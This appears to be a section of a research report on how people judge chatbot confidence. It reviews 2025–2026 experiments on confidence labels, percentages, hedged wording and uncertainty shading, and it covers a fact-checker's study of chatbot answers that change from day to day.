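*What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) compared models' internal confidence in their answers with readers' confidence in the same answers. Readers tended to overestimate the models' accuracy when they saw the usual explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, readers' confidence came closer to the model's, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

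People also seem to assume that machines are confident. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) reports seven experiments, each with 52 to 113 participants, who watched another person or an AI system make a series of choices. In the first experiment, the agents chose which of two noisy images contained a faint striped pattern. The agents never stated their confidence, and participants rated how confident each one seemed. The same rules generated both agents' choices and response times, yet participants rated the AI as more confident.

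The effect also appeared with general-knowledge questions but was weaker when the agents judged emotions. In the last experiment, the researchers changed what participants believed about the agents' ability and found that these beliefs helped cause the difference. HotHardware's *The Confidence Trap* reports that an agent also seemed more confident when it answered quickly or when the choice looked easy.

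WSN (2026), the student newspaper of New York University, describes another 2026 experiment, in which 240 people rated slower chatbot replies as more useful and intelligent than the same replies delivered faster. The two findings are compatible, because people can think that a slow answer is less certain but better considered. In both cases, though, they draw conclusions from a delay that may only be due to a busy server.

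Readers form an impression of how certain an answer is even without a confidence figure, and they often assume too much certainty. A display of confidence has to correct that impression.

### Labels, percentages and hedged wording

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of such displays. Several of the researchers did the work at Meta. Each of 5,151 US adults saw a screenshot of one question and a chatbot's reply, about caring for a snake plant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Half of the versions contained a wrong answer. For the drug question, the wrong answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg instead of 100 mg.

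Some screenshots had no indicator of reliability. The others showed one of these:

- a "high" or "low" confidence label below the reply
- the same label in a more prominent bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons for the sources
- source icons and a sentence that expressed confidence or doubt

Participants rated the reply and the chatbot, learned whether the answer was right, and then gave their final impression. The next table shows their first ratings of the reply's accuracy, from 1 to 5, for the displays that expressed high or low confidence.

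| Replies compared | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Right answers | 3.77 |
| Wrong answers | 3.62 |
| High confidence | 3.77 |
| Low confidence | 3.62 |

Stating high confidence raised a reply's rating by the same amount as being right. Both effects were small, and even replies marked as low confidence scored above the middle of the scale. Labels, bubbles, percentages and hedged sentences did not differ reliably in how they affected ratings.

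Warren and colleagues also compared the average rating for each type of display with the rating when there was no indicator, and found little difference. Each display's average combines its high-confidence and low-confidence versions. A display that works well should raise trust in some answers and lower it in others, so its average effect could be close to zero.

Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of display no longer affected their trust. Average trust rose by 0.45 points after a right answer and fell by 1.42 after a wrong one. Confidence displays may still be useful in ordinary use, where people have to decide whether to trust an answer before they know if it is right.

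Trust fell further after a wrong answer if it had been displayed with high confidence, and Warren and colleagues suggest that cautious displays may therefore be better. But they measured only people's opinions of the chatbot. Participants didn't have to accept or reject any answers, so the results don't show how many correct answers people would reject because of a cautious display.

Readers may also interpret a percentage differently, so even a perfectly calibrated figure can mislead some of them. Before the experiment, the researchers interviewed eight people aged 16 to 29 and showed them a reply marked "85%". Some took this as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the reply that was accurate or the share that came from the cited source. One said that high confidence would mean the system had already checked the answer, so she would not need to. Several changed their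 interpretation during the interview.

### Effects on decisions

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues measured decisions directly by giving 184 people 20 difficult logic puzzles with five options each. For each puzzle, participants chose an answer on their own, saw advice labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answer. The advice was scripted and was right on half of the puzzles.

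On eight puzzles, the confidence label matched the quality of the advice, with high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one. On seven, the label was misleading, with high confidence in a wrong answer or low confidence in a right one. The other five had a medium confidence label.

| | Label suited the advice | Label did the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy after seeing the advice | 20 points | 2 points |
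| Giving up a right answer after wrong advice | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Keeping a wrong answer despite right advice | 0.54 | 6.29 |

The last two rows are odds ratios. A value above 1 means more people made the harmful choice than the better one. More people gave up a right answer when wrong advice had a high-confidence label, though most kept theirs. When right advice had a low-confidence label, most people who had started with a wrong answer stayed with it, a harm of caution that opinion ratings don't measure.

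Fregosi and colleagues tested discrimination, as this report uses the term, although they call the suitable labels calibrated. The suitable labels gave high confidence for every right answer and low confidence for every wrong one, which would give an AUROC of 1. The opposite labels would give an AUROC of 0. Real models fall between these values, and even a calibrated model is wrong on some of its high-confidence answers, so the benefit of real confidence scores is probably smaller than 20 points.

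Each puzzle always came with the same advice and label, so differences between puzzles could explain part of the gap. All the advice had a label, so the experiment cannot show whether good labels are better than none.

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) reported less encouraging results from a comparison with unlabelled answers. In the study, 192 people received eight difficult medical questions with prepared answers from GPT-4o-mini, and four of the answers were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The other three groups saw, respectively, a single score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each reasoning step, and red shading on individual words.

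| Display | Agreement with the chatbot | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| Whole answer | No increase | Less confidence in their own answers |
| Reasoning steps | No increase | Less confidence in their own answers, less outside checking |
| Individual words | Increased | |

None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. The diagram led people to do fewer web searches and open fewer links, so they relied more on the chatbot's own description of its uncertainty.

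The shading came from token probabilities, while the model wrote the other scores itself, so the groups saw different kinds of confidence as well as different amounts of detail. The researchers also kept overconfident scores, because current models produce them. Readers may have thought that little shading marked a verified fact, when it only meant that the word was a likely continuation of the text. This could explain why agreement rose, but the experiment did not test it.

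Verbal hedges can make people rely less on wrong answers, but the wording matters. Villavicencio and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." did this more effectively than an impersonal phrase about uncertainty. Warren and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which highlighting uncertain passages reduced reliance on wrong answers but also led people to reject more right ones. The general warning in the first table had a similar effect.

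None of these experiments showed readers lists of alternative answers with probabilities, like those Puri and colleagues trained their model to write. A list might help a reader who recognises the right answer in second place, but it might also make a correct first answer look doubtful. Researchers could test this by showing the same answers in four forms (plain, with a percentage, with a hedge and in a list) and counting how often readers accept wrong answers and reject correct ones.

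### Answers that change from day to day

Someone who asks a chatbot a question only once won't see that its answers disagree unless the software compares several of them, but a hedge in the one answer can still warn them. Full Fact, a UK fact-checking charity, studied this in leading public chatbots for its 2026 report *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. Its staff asked the chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and annotated the replies to 22 questions by hand. The topics ranged from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

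Full Fact judged the answers on five qualities, including consistency, whether the chatbot expressed uncertainty, and whether its information was up to date. Many answers were reliable. Full Fact found clear failures of consistency in a handful of cases, including one model that stopped giving a coherent answer. Some answers also gave outdated figures or presented rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

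Suppose a chatbot gives an outdated benefit rate on one day in five and the correct rate on the others. A tester who asks every day for ten weeks would see about 14 wrong answers out of 70 and know there was a problem. Someone who asks once has a 20% chance of getting the wrong rate.

Changes in a model's answers from day to day may reflect the company's updates to the model or changes in the web pages it uses, as well as the model's spread of probability over several answers.

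Few people seem to make such comparisons themselves. In a survey of 1,000 US chatbot users, Warren and colleagues asked about seven ways of checking an answer. Comparing several chatbots and asking the chatbot for a confidence rating were the least common. Looking for more information online was one of the most common. About 95% of respondents said they checked answers at least some of the time, but only 14 said they always did.

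### From the laboratory to ordinary use

The chatbots in these experiments made far more errors than many people see in daily use. Marcoccia and colleagues' chatbot was almost always wrong, and the advice in the puzzle and medical experiments was wrong half the time. Someone whose chatbot answers 95% of their usual questions correctly may stop reading its warnings. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether a chatbot that is usually right would reduce people's "I don't know" answers as much.

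People also use the same chatbot for months and may learn that its "80%" is too high, or that it hedges every answer and the hedges are meaningless. Warren and colleagues showed each person a single screenshot, so participants couldn't learn this, ask a follow-up question or open a source. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether people who rejected the chatbot's answer had looked it up elsewhere.

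The stakes were also low, since losing 10 cents is much less serious than taking the wrong dose of a drug. In the survey, 79% of people said it was important to know when a chatbot is unsure about health. Warren and colleagues suggest that confidence displays had less effect on medical answers in their experiment, but they found no significant difference between topics in how much high or low confidence changed the accuracy ratings.

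A company could test confidence figures on real users by showing them to a random half. It would have difficulty knowing which answers were right, because users often ask about things they don't know, and many never find out whether the answer they accepted was wrong.
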